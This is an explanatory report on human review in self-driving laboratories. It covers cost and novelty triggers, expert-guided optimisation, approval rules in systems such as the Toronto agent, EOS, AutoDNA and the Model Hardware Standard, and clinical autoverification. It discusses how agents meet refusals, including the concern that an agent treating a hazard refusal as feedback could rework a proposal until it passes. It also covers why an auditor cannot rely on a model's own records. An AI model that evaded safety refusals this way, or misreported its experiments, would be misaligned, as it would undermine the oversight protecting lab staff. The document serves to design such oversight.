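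The number of reaction steps seems to account for many of the failures in the automated drug search by McDonald and colleagues. The platform successfully made 40 of 79 molecules in the first round, when its plans averaged 2.4 steps, and 70 of 106 in the second, when they averaged 1.4. If every step is equally likely to work, the success rate per step was about 75% in the first round and 74% in the second. Shorter plans could therefore explain nearly all of the improvement, although the chemists also credit adjustments they made between rounds. Steps are easy to count, and a reviewer would understand why a long plan had been flagged.

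A laboratory can test a novelty score on its own records. It calculates the score for each past run using only data from before the run, then compares the failure rates of high-scoring and low-scoring runs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 past runs failed. If ten were among the 100 highest-scoring runs, 10% of that group failed, compared with 1.1% of the rest, so a review threshold of 1.3% would separate them. If only two were in that group, the score did no better than chance.

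The test should count failed runs and worthless runs separately. A run stopped by a broken pump has failed, but a run with a poor yield in an unexplored region can be useful because it steers the software away from that region.

### Cheap tests that earn an expensive one

Multi-fidelity optimisation uses cheap, approximate tests to decide which candidates should get an expensive, accurate one. In the dye laboratory, the cheap test is the one-hour lamp test and the expensive one is the three-month weathering test. Suppose the lamp test costs $20, the weathering test costs $1,000, one candidate in ten would survive weathering, and a dye that survives is worth $5,000. The lamp test passes 80% of the dyes that would survive weathering and 20% of those that would not.

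Weathering an untested dye loses $500 on average, because the test costs $1,000 and a 10% chance of $5,000 is worth $500. If the laboratory tests dyes with the lamp first, 26% pass, and each of those has a 31% chance of being good. Weathering a dye that passed is worth about $540 on average after paying for the weathering test. Testing a dye with the lamp and weathering it only if it passes gains about $120 on average.

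A fixed sequence of tests would put every dye under the lamp first. Multi-fidelity optimisation updates its estimates after each result and can change the order of the tests. If several close relatives of a new dye have already survived weathering, the new dye's chance of being good might rise to 50%. Weathering it first is then worth $1,500, compared with $1,480 for using the lamp first. The lamp result could not improve the decision, because even a dye that failed the lamp test would have a 20% chance of being good, which is just enough to break even on weathering.

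The lamp test also has to help distinguish good dyes from bad ones. If it passed half of each, the laboratory would pay for the test without learning anything about which dyes were good.

### A drug search with three levels of testing

McDonald and colleagues used three levels of test and gave each a relative cost based mainly on how long it took. Docking, a computer simulation of how a molecule fits into a protein, had a relative cost of 0.01. A single-dose laboratory test had a relative cost of 0.2. A dose–response test, which measures the effect at several concentrations to find the molecule's potency, had a relative cost of 1.0.

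For every molecule, their software predicts a result and a variance at each level, then enlarges the variance of the cheaper tests. It chooses the molecule and test pair with the greatest expected improvement at the highest level. To fill a batch, it simulates possible results for that test, updates the model and chooses again until it has spent the budget. The enlarged variance makes it select cheap tests more often, until their results reduce the uncertainty.

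The team first tested the method on published data for five proteins, measuring how quickly it rediscovered the best known inhibitors. For complement factor D, it found these inhibitors at a rate about 30% higher than the next-best method. After sampling 18% of that data set, it had found 70% of the top 1% of molecules but only 30% of the top 10%, so it is better suited to finding a few excellent candidates than many good ones.

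The new method worked best when the cheap tests predicted the expensive one moderately well, particularly when the molecules were diverse. When the cheap tests predicted it closely, it was better to use a conventional funnel, which runs the cheap tests on every molecule and sends only the best on to the expensive one. Using only the expensive test was most efficient when the cheap tests hardly predicted its results.

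The team then searched for new inhibitors of histone deacetylase, an enzyme that helps control gene activity. They excluded a chemical group that makes most existing inhibitors hard to deliver and to dose safely.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules docked | 3,385 | 380 |
| Molecules chosen for single-dose tests | 261 | 336 |
| Syntheses attempted by the platform | 79 | 106 |
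| Successful syntheses | 40 | 70 |
| Molecules chosen for dose–response tests | 0 | 8 |

The two rounds took a month of weekday work. Chemists managed to make five of the eight molecules chosen for dose–response tests. The search found several inhibitors that worked at concentrations below one micromolar, though none was as potent as the natural product used for comparison. The paper attributes 29% of the second round's budget to the eight expensive tests, but at its stated prices those tests would have used 8%.

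If the laboratory had held only dose–response tests for approval, a reviewer would have had eight proposals to read in a month, or about 4% of the physical experiments. Multi-fidelity optimisation can therefore limit how many proposals a cost trigger sends to a reviewer, who also sees the results of cheaper tests with each one. A hazard check is still needed, and the team's planning software separately removed reactions that the platform could not carry out safely, such as those using hydrogen gas.

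### What a person adds at the expensive step

Chemists carried out the expensive step of this campaign, making the selected molecules by hand and confirming their identity and purity. But the algorithm chose which molecules to make, and the team did not run a second campaign in which chemists could veto its choices.

The dye example shows what such a veto would have to achieve. Of 100 dyes, eight good ones and 18 bad ones pass the lamp test, and weathering all 26 brings the total cost to $28,000, or $3,500 per good dye. If a chemist reviews each of the 26 for $60 and rejects half of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones, the cost falls to about $2,700 per good dye. If the chemist rejects half of both groups, it rises to about $4,100, so the review saves money only if the chemist knows something that the lamp test did not reveal.

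There is evidence that algorithms can outperform chemists at choosing conditions for a well-defined reaction. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a comparison on existing data in which 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser each had 100 steps to improve a reaction's yield. The optimiser consistently exceeded 99%, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. But the chemists worked alone, so the comparison does not show how well they would have judged the optimiser's proposals.

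Experts may be more useful early in a campaign. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) cites work on a semiconductor process in which experts sped up the initial exploration but the algorithm was more efficient later. One suggested reason is that people tend to change only one or two variables at a time. Expensive tests usually come late in a campaign, when this kind of advice appears to help least.

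A chemist can also contribute preferences that no measurement supplies. In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) had chemists compare pairs of molecules to show how they would trade one property for another. Guided by these comparisons, the software recovered up to 16 of 37 known drugs for one protein and 37 of 58 for another after screening 6% of the library. These figures are for the whole method, so how much the chemists contributed is unclear. Still, a person is needed to decide whether more potency is worth some extra toxicity, even if predicting potency may not require one.

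Reviewers also need to know why the software chose an expensive test. In the drug search, it selected one molecule partly because testing it would help show how single-dose results related to dose–response results. A chemist who judged every proposal by how promising the molecule looked might reject a test like that. The selection formula in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* already subtracts a penalty for cost, so a reviewer who rejects a proposed experiment merely because it is expensive counts the cost twice.

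A scientist could review an experiment partway through. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) extends Bayesian optimisation to experiments with several stages, so that the software can act on an intermediate measurement before the final one. A laboratory could hold the sample at that point so that a reviewer can check the intermediate result before the expensive stage begins.

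### An AI advisor that watches for stalled progress

Software can also use its own predictions to decide when to consult a person. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, suggests asking at every step, only when the model is uncertain, or when many candidates score almost equally well. In the last case, little is lost by letting a chemist choose, and the chemist may know which candidate is easiest to make.

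Dai, Chan and colleagues (2025), from Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, used the progress of a whole campaign as the trigger for referral to a scientist. Their paper, *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, describes an "AI advisor" for Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne. Polybot made transistors from polymers that conduct both ions and electrons, and its software varied conditions such as the concentration, temperature and speed at which the robot deposited the polymer.

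The advisor analyses results as they arrive, compares how different search algorithms perform and shows scientists the trends. When progress slows, it prompts them to consider changing the algorithm or the range of conditions. When gains in performance began to shrink in the test campaign, the advisor suggested another algorithm. The scientists switched, and performance improved significantly. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *“AI adviser” accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials*, the advisor also found that deposition speed contributed most to the improvement, so the scientists widened the range of speeds, which brought further gains. The campaign took 64 experiments out of more than 4,300 possible combinations.

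The university's announcement, *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control* by Dailing, reports a 150% increase in performance over material made with the previous leading technique. This figure does not compare the campaign with an otherwise identical one without the advisor. It also combines the effects of the automated search, the new algorithm and the wider range of speeds, so it does not measure how much the scientists' judgement added.

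This arrangement takes little of the scientists' time, because they review the strategy rather than each run. They can also ignore a prompt, so the machines do not have to wait for an answer. But slow progress can have causes other than a poor strategy. If each run has a 10% chance of beating the best result so far, ten runs in a row will fail 35% of the time. A long stall can also mean that the software has already found the best conditions. And a campaign can be making excellent progress just before it proposes something dangerous, so the advisor cannot replace a hazard trigger.

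### Limiting the number of questions to an expert

*Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the concerns that people may be consulted too often and that their advice may be bad. In its method, the expert only has to accept or reject a proposed experiment.

At each step, the algorithm finds an ordinary candidate, based on the experimental results alone, and an expert-guided candidate, which also accounts for what the expert is likely to accept. It gives priority to the guided candidate if that candidate could still plausibly be the best and its predicted result is uncertain enough (by default, at least a third as uncertain as the ordinary candidate's). The uncertainty condition prevents confident but mistaken advice from trapping the search in a region where the model's predictions are already fairly certain. If the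 guided candidate fails either condition, the algorithm runs the ordinary one without asking anyone.

When the guided candidate meets both conditions, the algorithm queries the expert only if it cannot predict the expert's answer precisely enough from earlier answers. If the expert rejects the candidate, the algorithm searches for another.

Xu and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, so questions eventually become rare. In the simplest version, where the expert's opinion depends linearly on the settings, the number of questions after T steps is at most a constant times (log T)³. Without the constant, this limit is 98 questions for 100 steps (98%) and 781 for 10,000 steps (8%).

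The limit is much weaker for the more flexible model used in the experiments, where log T is raised to the power 3(d + 1) and d is the number of settings. With four settings, the limit is (log T)¹⁵, or about nine billion questions for a campaign of 100 steps. The proof therefore gives no practical limit for a campaign of realistic length. In a simulated test with four settings, however, the number of questions levelled off.

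The protection against bad advice is a limit on regret, the total shortfall from the best possible results. After n runs, regret is at most a constant multiplied by γ√n, where γ is the most that n results could reveal about the quantity being optimised. This limit does not depend on the expert, so it holds even if the expert deliberately gives bad advice. However, the default level of trust weakens the guarantee by making the constant 25% larger than it would be without an expert. The guaranteed rate of improvement stays the same.

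Both proofs assume that results change smoothly with the settings and that measurement errors are well behaved. The limit on questions to the expert also assumes that the expert's answers follow a fixed, smooth pattern with some random error. A chemist who learns from the campaign and starts giving different answers would break that assumption. The proofs do not show that good advice will speed up the search, and Xu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to guarantee both faster progress and protection from bad advice.

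Four scientists with postdoctoral-level knowledge of the field took part in tests of the method on four battery design tasks. Judging a design took between a few seconds and several minutes, while making and testing a real cell takes at least a week. Each scientist judged 50 random designs in advance, and the software used a model of those answers in place of the scientist during the optimisation.

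On the two tasks involving familiar kinds of electrolyte, the material that carries ions through the battery, the method beat every alternative. The other two tasks involved newer materials, and the designs scientists picked on their own were worse than random choices. Older methods that relied heavily on expert advice performed poorly on these tasks, while the new method gradually gave the advice less weight and did as well as ordinary optimisation.

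This is a problem for novelty triggers, which send people the proposals on which experience is least likely to help. The sample was small, with four scientists and two unfamiliar tasks, and choosing a design is harder than recognising a bad one. Still, a laboratory should not assume that a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors in routine chemistry would do as well with a new class of material.

Other methods use a preset schedule to reduce the expert's influence. Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024) developed an earlier method, CoExBO, which explains each suggestion to the user and eventually behaves like ordinary Bayesian optimisation even if the user's advice is very bad. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) uses a similar safeguard, with a term that grows as the square of the number of steps and steadily reduces the weight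 of the expert's preferences. A schedule is easier to implement than judging the advice by its results, but it discounts good and bad advice alike. Its guarantee also applies only in the long run, so a campaign of 20 expensive experiments might end before bad advice had lost its influence.

None of these guarantees makes an experiment safe. In them, a bad run is one with a disappointing result, which later runs can make up for. The algorithm by Xu and colleagues also runs some experiments without asking the expert, including ones the expert might have rejected. It suits choosing which electrolyte to try, but a proposal that could start a fire needs a separate rule requiring the lab to always wait for the expert's answer.

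### Do novelty triggers hold back discoveries?

The most serious objection to novelty triggers is that they slow down the experiments scientists could learn the most from. In the drug search, McDonald and colleagues designed molecules to be more active than known ones. This put the molecules outside the range where the predictive models were reliable and gave them high predictive variance. In the first round, the software concentrated its single-dose tests on a family of compounds that chemists had barely explored for this purpose. A trigger based on variance could have held much of the search for review, even though the individual tests were small and fairly cheap.

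The usual reply is that holding an experiment for review only delays it. A day's delay for a few molecules matters little in a search that works in weekly rounds, but it matters more in a fast loop where each result determines the next experiment.

That reply holds only if reviewers approve the good proposals. Suppose they wrongly reject 10% of them, and a discovery depends on five unusual experiments in succession. All five would be approved only 59% of the time, so the laboratory would lose about two such discoveries in five. The battery results suggest that wrong rejections may be more common with unfamiliar materials. A long queue also loses discoveries if the campaign ends before anyone reviews the waiting proposals.

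The expected-cost rule avoids much of this, because it holds unfamiliar experiments only when a failure would be costly. The software in Leone and D'Auria's *A Safety-Governed Architecture for Adaptive Sequential Evidence Selection from Pre-Recorded Gait Data* (2026) separates novelty from risk. It scores possible measurements for information and variety, but fixed safety rules determine what may proceed, and only moderate- or high-risk actions need human approval. The main test replayed recordings of 64 people walking and involved no human approvals, so it does not show how this approach would work in a laboratory.

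Reviewers can also approve a range of conditions instead of a single run. A chemist who is satisfied with an unfamiliar reagent at 60 °C might approve it from 40 to 80 °C, so that follow-up experiments in that range do not have to wait for review.

Another approach is to let the software choose part of each batch. *BO-Muse* (2023) pairs one experiment chosen by a person with one chosen by an algorithm, and the person and the algorithm both learn from the results. Its mathematical analysis shows that the search converges whatever the person chooses, because the algorithm keeps exploring. A laboratory could similarly reserve part of each batch for unfamiliar experiments that have passed the hazard checks and cost less than a set amount.

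The records don't show which rejections were mistakes, so the laboratory should audit rejected proposals as well as unflagged ones. It could run a random tenth of the rejected proposals that are cheap and pose no hazard. If those are useful as often as the approved ones, the reviews are only taking up time.

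## Reports from automated laboratories on what runs without approval

Several automated laboratories have published descriptions of what their software may do without approval. They mostly check whether a request falls within an approved campaign, or whether it changes anything. They do not estimate the risk of each experiment, which the expected-cost rule would require.

### One approval for a whole campaign

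The Toronto system is unusually well documented. In an account published in November 2026, Liu and colleagues described giving an agent 28 finished mixtures to measure by liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry. Each mixture sat in its own well, a small chamber on a plastic plate, and each measurement used one injection into the instrument.

The researcher approved the wells, method and injection budget once, on a single card. If the researcher had denied approval, the plan would have remained a draft for the agent to revise. Within those limits, the agent chose the next well, repeated measurements that looked faulty and could end the campaign once it had an answer. It had no means of approving a campaign, running an unregistered sample, deleting records or altering the log of its own requests.

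The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The log includes only messages, so the researcher may have been watching the screen. But if every injection had needed a click to approve it, someone would have had to be there for all 13 submissions.

People finished the hazardous part of the work before the agent took any measurements. The agent proposed the set of reactions, and chemists reviewed the design. People then mixed the oxidants, including bleach and potassium permanganate, with the starting material by hand, left the plate for 16 hours and neutralised the remaining oxidant.

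A bad injection at that point wastes little. Liu and colleagues allowed 15 minutes per injection in their simulated campaigns, which is a loss of $7.50 at the $30 per idle hour assumed earlier. A $60 review pays for itself only when the loss is above $67, so the expected-cost rule would also let these injections run without individual review. It might not if the agent were choosing which reactions to prepare, the next step Liu and colleagues propose.

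### Twelve refusals in 465 requests

The 12 requests that the automatic checks refused or deferred, out of 465, had six causes.

| Cause | Requests |
|---|---|
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| The researcher had not switched on the agent's permission to act | 1 |
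| The queue had reached its limit of 20 runs | 1 |

The overall refusal rate of 2.6% understates how often the checks blocked sample submissions, because most requests did not involve submitting a sample. Ten of the 12 refusals did. The agent also made 31 successful submissions, 11 of them before the campaign began. If each request covered one well, the checks refused about a quarter of the agent's attempts to use the instrument.

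The agent turned to a person after only one of the refusals. When it tried to make an injection before the researcher had given it permission to act, it posted the request in the project's shared workspace for the researcher to review. It handled the others itself, for example by resubmitting wells one at a time after a conflict over the instrument.

The agent was instructed to use a refusal as feedback for correcting its proposal. That is sensible when the software refuses because the instrument is busy. If the software had refused a reaction as dangerous, the same instruction could encourage the agent to keep adjusting the proposal until some version passed. A laboratory should therefore let the agent retry after an operational refusal but send any refusal for hazard to a person.

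None of the 12 refusals involved the limits on the researcher's card, because the agent did not try to use a well outside the approved list, an unapproved method or more injections than the budget allowed. The campaign is therefore evidence that this agent stayed within its limits, but it did not test how well the checks would stop an agent that tried to exceed them.

All 12 refusals in the exported log came in the first 52 minutes, when the researcher was also changing the controls. A laboratory copying the arrangement might want someone nearby for the first hour. One more refusal came at the end, after the researchers had exported the log. The researcher wanted to repeat two failed wells, but the system rejected the agent's request because someone was operating the instrument directly through the manufacturer's software.

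All of these checks are operational rather than chemical, which is why Liu and colleagues suggest adding El Agente Seguro.

### A budget change outside the approval step

The most revealing problem in the Toronto campaign was that the researcher raised the injection limit from 20 to 30 outside the approval step. The laboratory's rules barred the agent from changing its own limits, but they gave the researcher no proper way to change them either. People often revise a plan once they see early results, and a system that doesn't allow for this invites workarounds. A fairly simple remedy is to show the old and new limits on a new approval card and block every other way of editing them.

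The size of the budget can also affect whether the agent finds the best mixture. Liu and colleagues ran 23 simulated campaigns in which the agent chose wells and received the stored measurements. With a budget of one or two injections, it never identified the best mixture. With four, it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more it always succeeded.

It typically reached the best mixture at about the seventh injection. When its budget covered all 28 wells, however, it worked through the plate in order and didn't reach the best mixture until the 21st injection. This happened in a single campaign, so the pattern needs confirmation, but a researcher who sets a generous limit to avoid interruptions may slow the search as well as weaken control over it.

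The Toronto team has not tested human review triggered by a preset condition, which selective review depends on. Nobody used the emergency stop during the physical campaign either. The stop blocks new submissions but lets an injection already under way finish. That is reasonable for a measurement lasting a few minutes, but an overheating reaction would need a stop that also cut the heat.

### Approval for every change

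*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent with a different rule for what needs approval. The agent works within the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), software that schedules a laboratory's instruments and robots. It has more than 40 tools. Those that only read information, such as a device's state or past results, run automatically, but every operation that changes something needs the user's explicit approval.

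This rule does not require predicting risk, so a poor risk estimate cannot let a dangerous change through without review. However, it produces many false alarms, because harmless changes need approval just as dangerous ones do. If the Toronto laboratory had applied the rule to each submission, its researcher would have had to approve all 31 injections.

How many experiments one approval covers depends on what counts as an operation. In one demonstration, a user asked the EOS agent for a campaign of 30 colour-mixing experiments. The agent loaded a virtual laboratory, registered the protocol and submitted the campaign. The EOS rule requires approval for each of those three operations, but the optimisation software can then choose the individual mixtures. Once a campaign is running, EOS therefore works much like the Toronto system, even though every change nominally needs approval.

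The tests of EOS also suggest which errors an approver has to catch. Before a protocol can run, software checks that its devices exist, its steps fit together and its values are within range. In 65 attempts at four colour-mixing tasks, the agent produced a correct protocol 63 times. One of the two failed protocols was missing a line of code, and the other mixed the colours without first fetching a beaker.

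If the missing beaker caused a spill, that would make one bad plan in 65, or about 1.5%. This is slightly above the example laboratory's 1.3% threshold for a $5,000 loss, though a spill of coloured liquid would cost far less. One error is also too few to estimate the rate reliably.

Other mistakes were harder to see. When Angelopoulos and colleagues asked the agent for a campaign to purify a drug compound by crystallisation, its first version optimised only the yield. The laboratory on which they had modelled the task also optimised purity and the removal of impurities. The agent also varied the shaking speed, which that laboratory kept constant. In another task, it assumed that a balance did not need zeroing. Software can accept a plan that differs from what the scientist intended, so the approver has to know what the scientist wanted to find out.

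Approvers may also know less about a plan when an agent writes it. Entering the crystallisation protocol by hand took at least 3,800 clicks and keystrokes, compared with about 140 with the agent. Someone who approves a finished diagram can easily skip over a wrong value that they might have noticed while entering it by hand.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found that most errors arose because the agent made assumptions instead of asking. When they gave it a tool for asking the scientist up to ten questions, it noticed that the crystallisation request named no objectives and asked for them. The agent starts this form of escalation itself, so it must recognise when it lacks information. Models differed widely in how readily they escalated in the earlier tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, which suggests that a laboratory should not rely on this form of escalation alone.

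All three laboratories in the EOS tests were simulated. The team measured whether protocols were correct and how many actions it took to specify them, but did not measure how carefully people read approval requests or how often they refused them.

Osprey, another framework for AI agents, requires a person to approve the plan before any hardware runs. A reviewer who reads the whole plan is more likely to notice that a beaker is missing than one who approves the steps one at a time. But if the agent can change the plan during the work, the laboratory has to decide which changes need a new approval. Replacing a heater with an identical one might not require approval, but raising the temperature probably should.

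### Limits held in the device driver

The Model Hardware Standard, a specification for connecting AI agents to physical devices, also uses reading and changing as its basic commands. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* gives getting a temperature and setting one as examples. The preview is open to selected laboratories and manufacturers, and noze's *Model Hardware Standard* gives its start date as 27 August 2026.

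Anthropic's announcement describes protective limits held in the driver, the software that translates between a computer and a device, but no step at which a person approves individual runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of limiting a robot arm's speed and angles. The driver uses information about the device to produce a reference file for the agent, which lists what the agent can measure and adjust and which safety limits apply.

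The person who connects a device supplies much of this information, by writing it in plain language or by answering an AI agent's questions. The laboratory therefore has to trust that person's knowledge of the equipment. If someone enters an arm's reach incorrectly, every agent that uses the driver will work from the wrong value. A second person should check the limits before the first run and again after anyone moves the device.

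Two robot arms can collide while each is within its permitted speed and angles, so a laboratory using driver limits still needs checks for the whole workspace. At the University of Washington, for example, a doctoral student used the standard to connect a robot arm and a liquid-handling machine so that they could pass plates without colliding.

The standard also lets an agent combine many commands in a program and run them without reasoning at each step. Anthropic describes an agent that adjusted a laser, used a camera to see where the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood the controls. It then wrote a fixed script that aligned the laser with a single command. A reviewer could check the finished script once and let it run many times. The driver's limits mattered most during the trial-and-error stage, when there was no script to check.

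QuEra Computing, which builds quantum computers, reports that an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its required frequency without human intervention 99.3% of the time. If a laser lost its frequency ten times a day, a person would have to step in about once every two weeks. Deciding when to call a person is comparatively easy here because the equipment can measure whether the recovery worked.

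Recognising that something has gone wrong can be harder. When Genentech researchers tested the standard on a routine protein measurement, foam in the samples caused errors. The researchers had to guide Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to recognise that the problem was physical and not a software bug. Limits on the machines' movements would not have revealed the foam, and an agent that mistakes foam for a bug has no reason to ask a person to check the bench. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight.

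Outside authorities may also help set some of these limits. The Next Web reports that Europe's Machinery Regulation will start to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027. The publication expects these functions to need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against European rules.

### AutoDNA and its missing approval step

AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns requests in ordinary language into experiments with DNA and RNA. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow that runs "without human intervention" once a user has stated the goal. *Nature* published the final version on 4 November 2026.

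One of AutoDNA's software agents plans the experiment, and another discards any procedure whose reagents are unavailable. A third writes the control code and checks it against the instruments' documentation. In a test for genetic material, this third agent found that the code had left out a transfer of reagents. Without the correction, the machines would have heated and measured empty wells.

AutoDNA can also change a procedure to suit the equipment. If the heater is busy, the software can rewrite the code to use another instrument that holds the same temperature. This avoids waiting for the heater, but it would break a rule against changing a plan after approval. A laboratory could avoid the conflict by approving a list of interchangeable instruments in advance.

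Limits like those in Toronto would be harder to set for AutoDNA, because its agents decide which factors to vary as they go along. While improving a method of making DNA, they chose a washing solution, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. The yield per step rose from 93% to 98%. When they tried to shorten the reaction, the yield fell slightly and they stopped. Anyone approving the range in advance would have needed to foresee the detergent. A limit based on the reagents in stock would be more practical, since the software can add only what people have supplied.

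Approving each physical operation would be impractical. In the Chinese news report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, 江 (2026) states that AutoDNA carried out 11,382 hardware operations to store digital information in DNA and read it back. If each approval took ten seconds, approving them all would take nearly 32 hours. Approval has to cover something larger than a single operation, such as the procedure or the purpose of the work.

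The lack of such a step drew criticism when the *Nature* paper appeared. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who objected that the operator sets up the work and can then no longer keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, which should include explicit human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

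The two scientists therefore agree that people should authorise some of the work, but they do not say which experiments would need authorisation or who would give it. AutoDNA is meant for people who are not experts, so the user who requests an experiment may be unable to judge the procedure, and asking for that user's approval would add little. The laboratory would need its own biologist to review requests, and that biologist would have limited time.

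Turner also quotes James Zou, who wrote a commentary on the research, as saying that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." AutoDNA tests its control code in a simulation before running it. This can catch an attempt to measure a sample before it has reached the instrument, but a harmful experiment with flawless code would pass. Turner wants laboratories to screen the proposed work itself, restrict access and record who authorised each experiment. He suggests testing the screening with agents that can use the whole system, because tests of written answers alone would not show what a user could get the laboratory to do.

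AutoDNA's demonstrations have posed limited risk so far because they involved only DNA and RNA, with no work on cells or animals. Turner notes that people built the laboratory, prepared reagents, refilled supplies and helped after a few equipment failures. But nobody had the job of deciding whether a given procedure should go ahead.

### Thousands of protein tests

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks combined a language model with a cloud laboratory. Their paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, is about cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the machinery of cells to make a protein in a mixture without living cells. *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, in Scientific American, reports that the system tested more than 36,000 unique mixtures in two months. The system cut the cost of making the protein by about 40% compared with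 a benchmark set by a Stanford University laboratory.

That is about 600 mixtures a day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 100 hours a day, which would require more than 12 reviewers working full shifts. At the example laboratory's escalation rate of 6.7%, about 40 mixtures a day would need review. One person could just manage that if the requests arrived during working hours. It would be simpler to approve the list of reagents and a maximum concentration for each, and let the software vary the mixtures within those limits.

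A list alone might not be enough. When the team gave GPT-5 access to new reagents, it tried to fit as many as possible into the mixtures, according to Joy Jiao of OpenAI. People had decided which reagents were available but were surprised by how the model used them. A novelty trigger based on distance from past experiments would probably have flagged these mixtures. If each mixture risked only a small amount of cheap material, reviewing them would have cost more than it saved. If some combinations were dangerous, separate limits on each reagent could miss them.

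One organisation can supply the software that chooses experiments while another owns the machines that run them. A budget set by the customer limits its spending but does not protect the laboratory's staff and equipment from accidents. The laboratory therefore needs its own rules for holding orders, even those the customer has approved. Because it receives orders from several customers, it can also notice when two individually harmless requests would put incompatible waste in the same container.

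Records matter more when one side cannot see what the other is doing. Reshma Shetty of Ginkgo told Michigan Public (2026) that her "really wild moment" came when she first saw a laboratory notebook entry written by the model. Such entries save time, but an auditor should not have to rely on the model's account of its experiments. The instruments' raw data and a log that the model cannot edit, like the one in Toronto, provide an independent record.

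### Where each system draws the line

For the systems that describe their controls in most detail, the arrangements compare as follows.

| System | Proceeds without approval | Needs a person | Software blocks | Who sets the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto agent | Measurements within an approved campaign | Approval of the limits and permission to act | Duplicates, conflicts and requests outside the limits | The researcher, using the agent's draft |
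| EOS agent | Reading records and device states | Every operation that changes something | Protocols with missing devices or values out of range | The developers, who classified the tools |
| Model Hardware Standard | Commands within a device's limits | Expert oversight, with no fixed approval point | Commands that break an enforced limit | The people who describe the device |
| AutoDNA | Planning, coding, running and revising experiments | Supplies and some repairs | Procedures without reagents; faulty code | The user's goal and the developers' checks |

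A laboratory could combine several of these arrangements. Driver limits could stop impossible or dangerous movements, a campaign approval could set the budget and materials, and the EOS rule could apply to any change in those settings. None of the four arrangements estimates the hazard of a proposed reaction, so the laboratory would have to add a separate hazard check.

### Counting the runs that nobody reviewed

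These accounts show that software can carry out long sequences of real work with few approvals. They also usefully describe wrong actions the software attempted, such as the duplicate requests in Toronto. They provide little basis for estimating how many runs should have had human review but didn't, because someone would have to examine the runs that went ahead and decide which should have waited.

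Cong, a scientist interviewed by the magazine GEN, compares automated laboratories to driverless cars and thinks people should choose the destination but need not always drive. He cited statistics comparing driverless cars with human drivers over the distance travelled. Laboratories have no comparable record, and their failures are harder to count than car crashes, which are usually obvious, because a bad experiment may produce only a wrong number.

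The 2026 preprint *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* lists silent failures, contamination, sample mix-ups and gradual drift among the problems of automated biology. Any of these can happen without triggering an alarm or breaking a campaign limit. For example, a laboratory could swap two samples on the first day and still complete hundreds of runs without failing a software check.

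Problems with an automated laboratory's results can go unnoticed until after publication. The A-Lab in Berkeley reported in 2023 that it had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a correction followed after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The dispute concerned the interpretation of results, not the approval of runs.

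The Toronto team checked its agent's work more than most teams did. Three organic chemists reviewed how the agent had identified the product, and a separate analysis with the instrument maker's software gave the same best mixture. The only wells without a usable signal in that analysis were the two that the agent had flagged as failed transfers. However, two failures are too few to measure the agent's reliability, because an agent that noticed only 22% of failed transfers would still have a 5% chance of catching both.

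Even if an independent chemist examined all 31 injections and judged that none should have waited for review, the true share that should have waited could still be nearly 10%, by the rule of three. The examination would take little work, because the Toronto system stores every request with its result in order, and the chemist could read the log and mark each injection that should have gone to a person. If other laboratories kept similar logs and had them checked the same way, their combined results would give the first usable estimate of how many experiments run without review when they need it.

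## Records of flagged review in clinical laboratories and DNA synthesis

For more than a decade, hospital laboratories and DNA synthesis companies have let software pass routine work and hold the rest for human review. They handle far more items than a self-driving laboratory does, and some have counted their errors. Hospitals call the practice autoverification. After an instrument measures a blood sample, software checks the result against a set of rules and either releases it to the doctor or holds it for a specialist.

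### The rules for releasing a blood result

*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the auto-verification rules at a 535-bed university hospital in Turkey, whose laboratory carries out about 270,000 tests a month. The software runs all the rules at once. If a result breaks any of them, the software sends it to a specialist and names the rule.

Some rules concern the instrument and the sample. The laboratory regularly measures control samples, and if those readings drift too far, the software stops releasing results for that test. The analyser also flags problems such as a clot or traces of the previous sample, and it checks the serum for interference. Burst red cells, for example, leak potassium and raise the potassium reading.

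Other rules set limits on the test result itself. Critical values, which need urgent medical attention, always go to a person. The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* also recommends this. For most other tests, the limits are the range for healthy people, widened by the measurement error the laboratory accepts.

Consistency checks compare results from the same patient. Direct bilirubin is one part of total bilirubin, so it cannot exceed the total. A very high potassium result alongside low calcium suggests that an additive from another tube has contaminated the sample.

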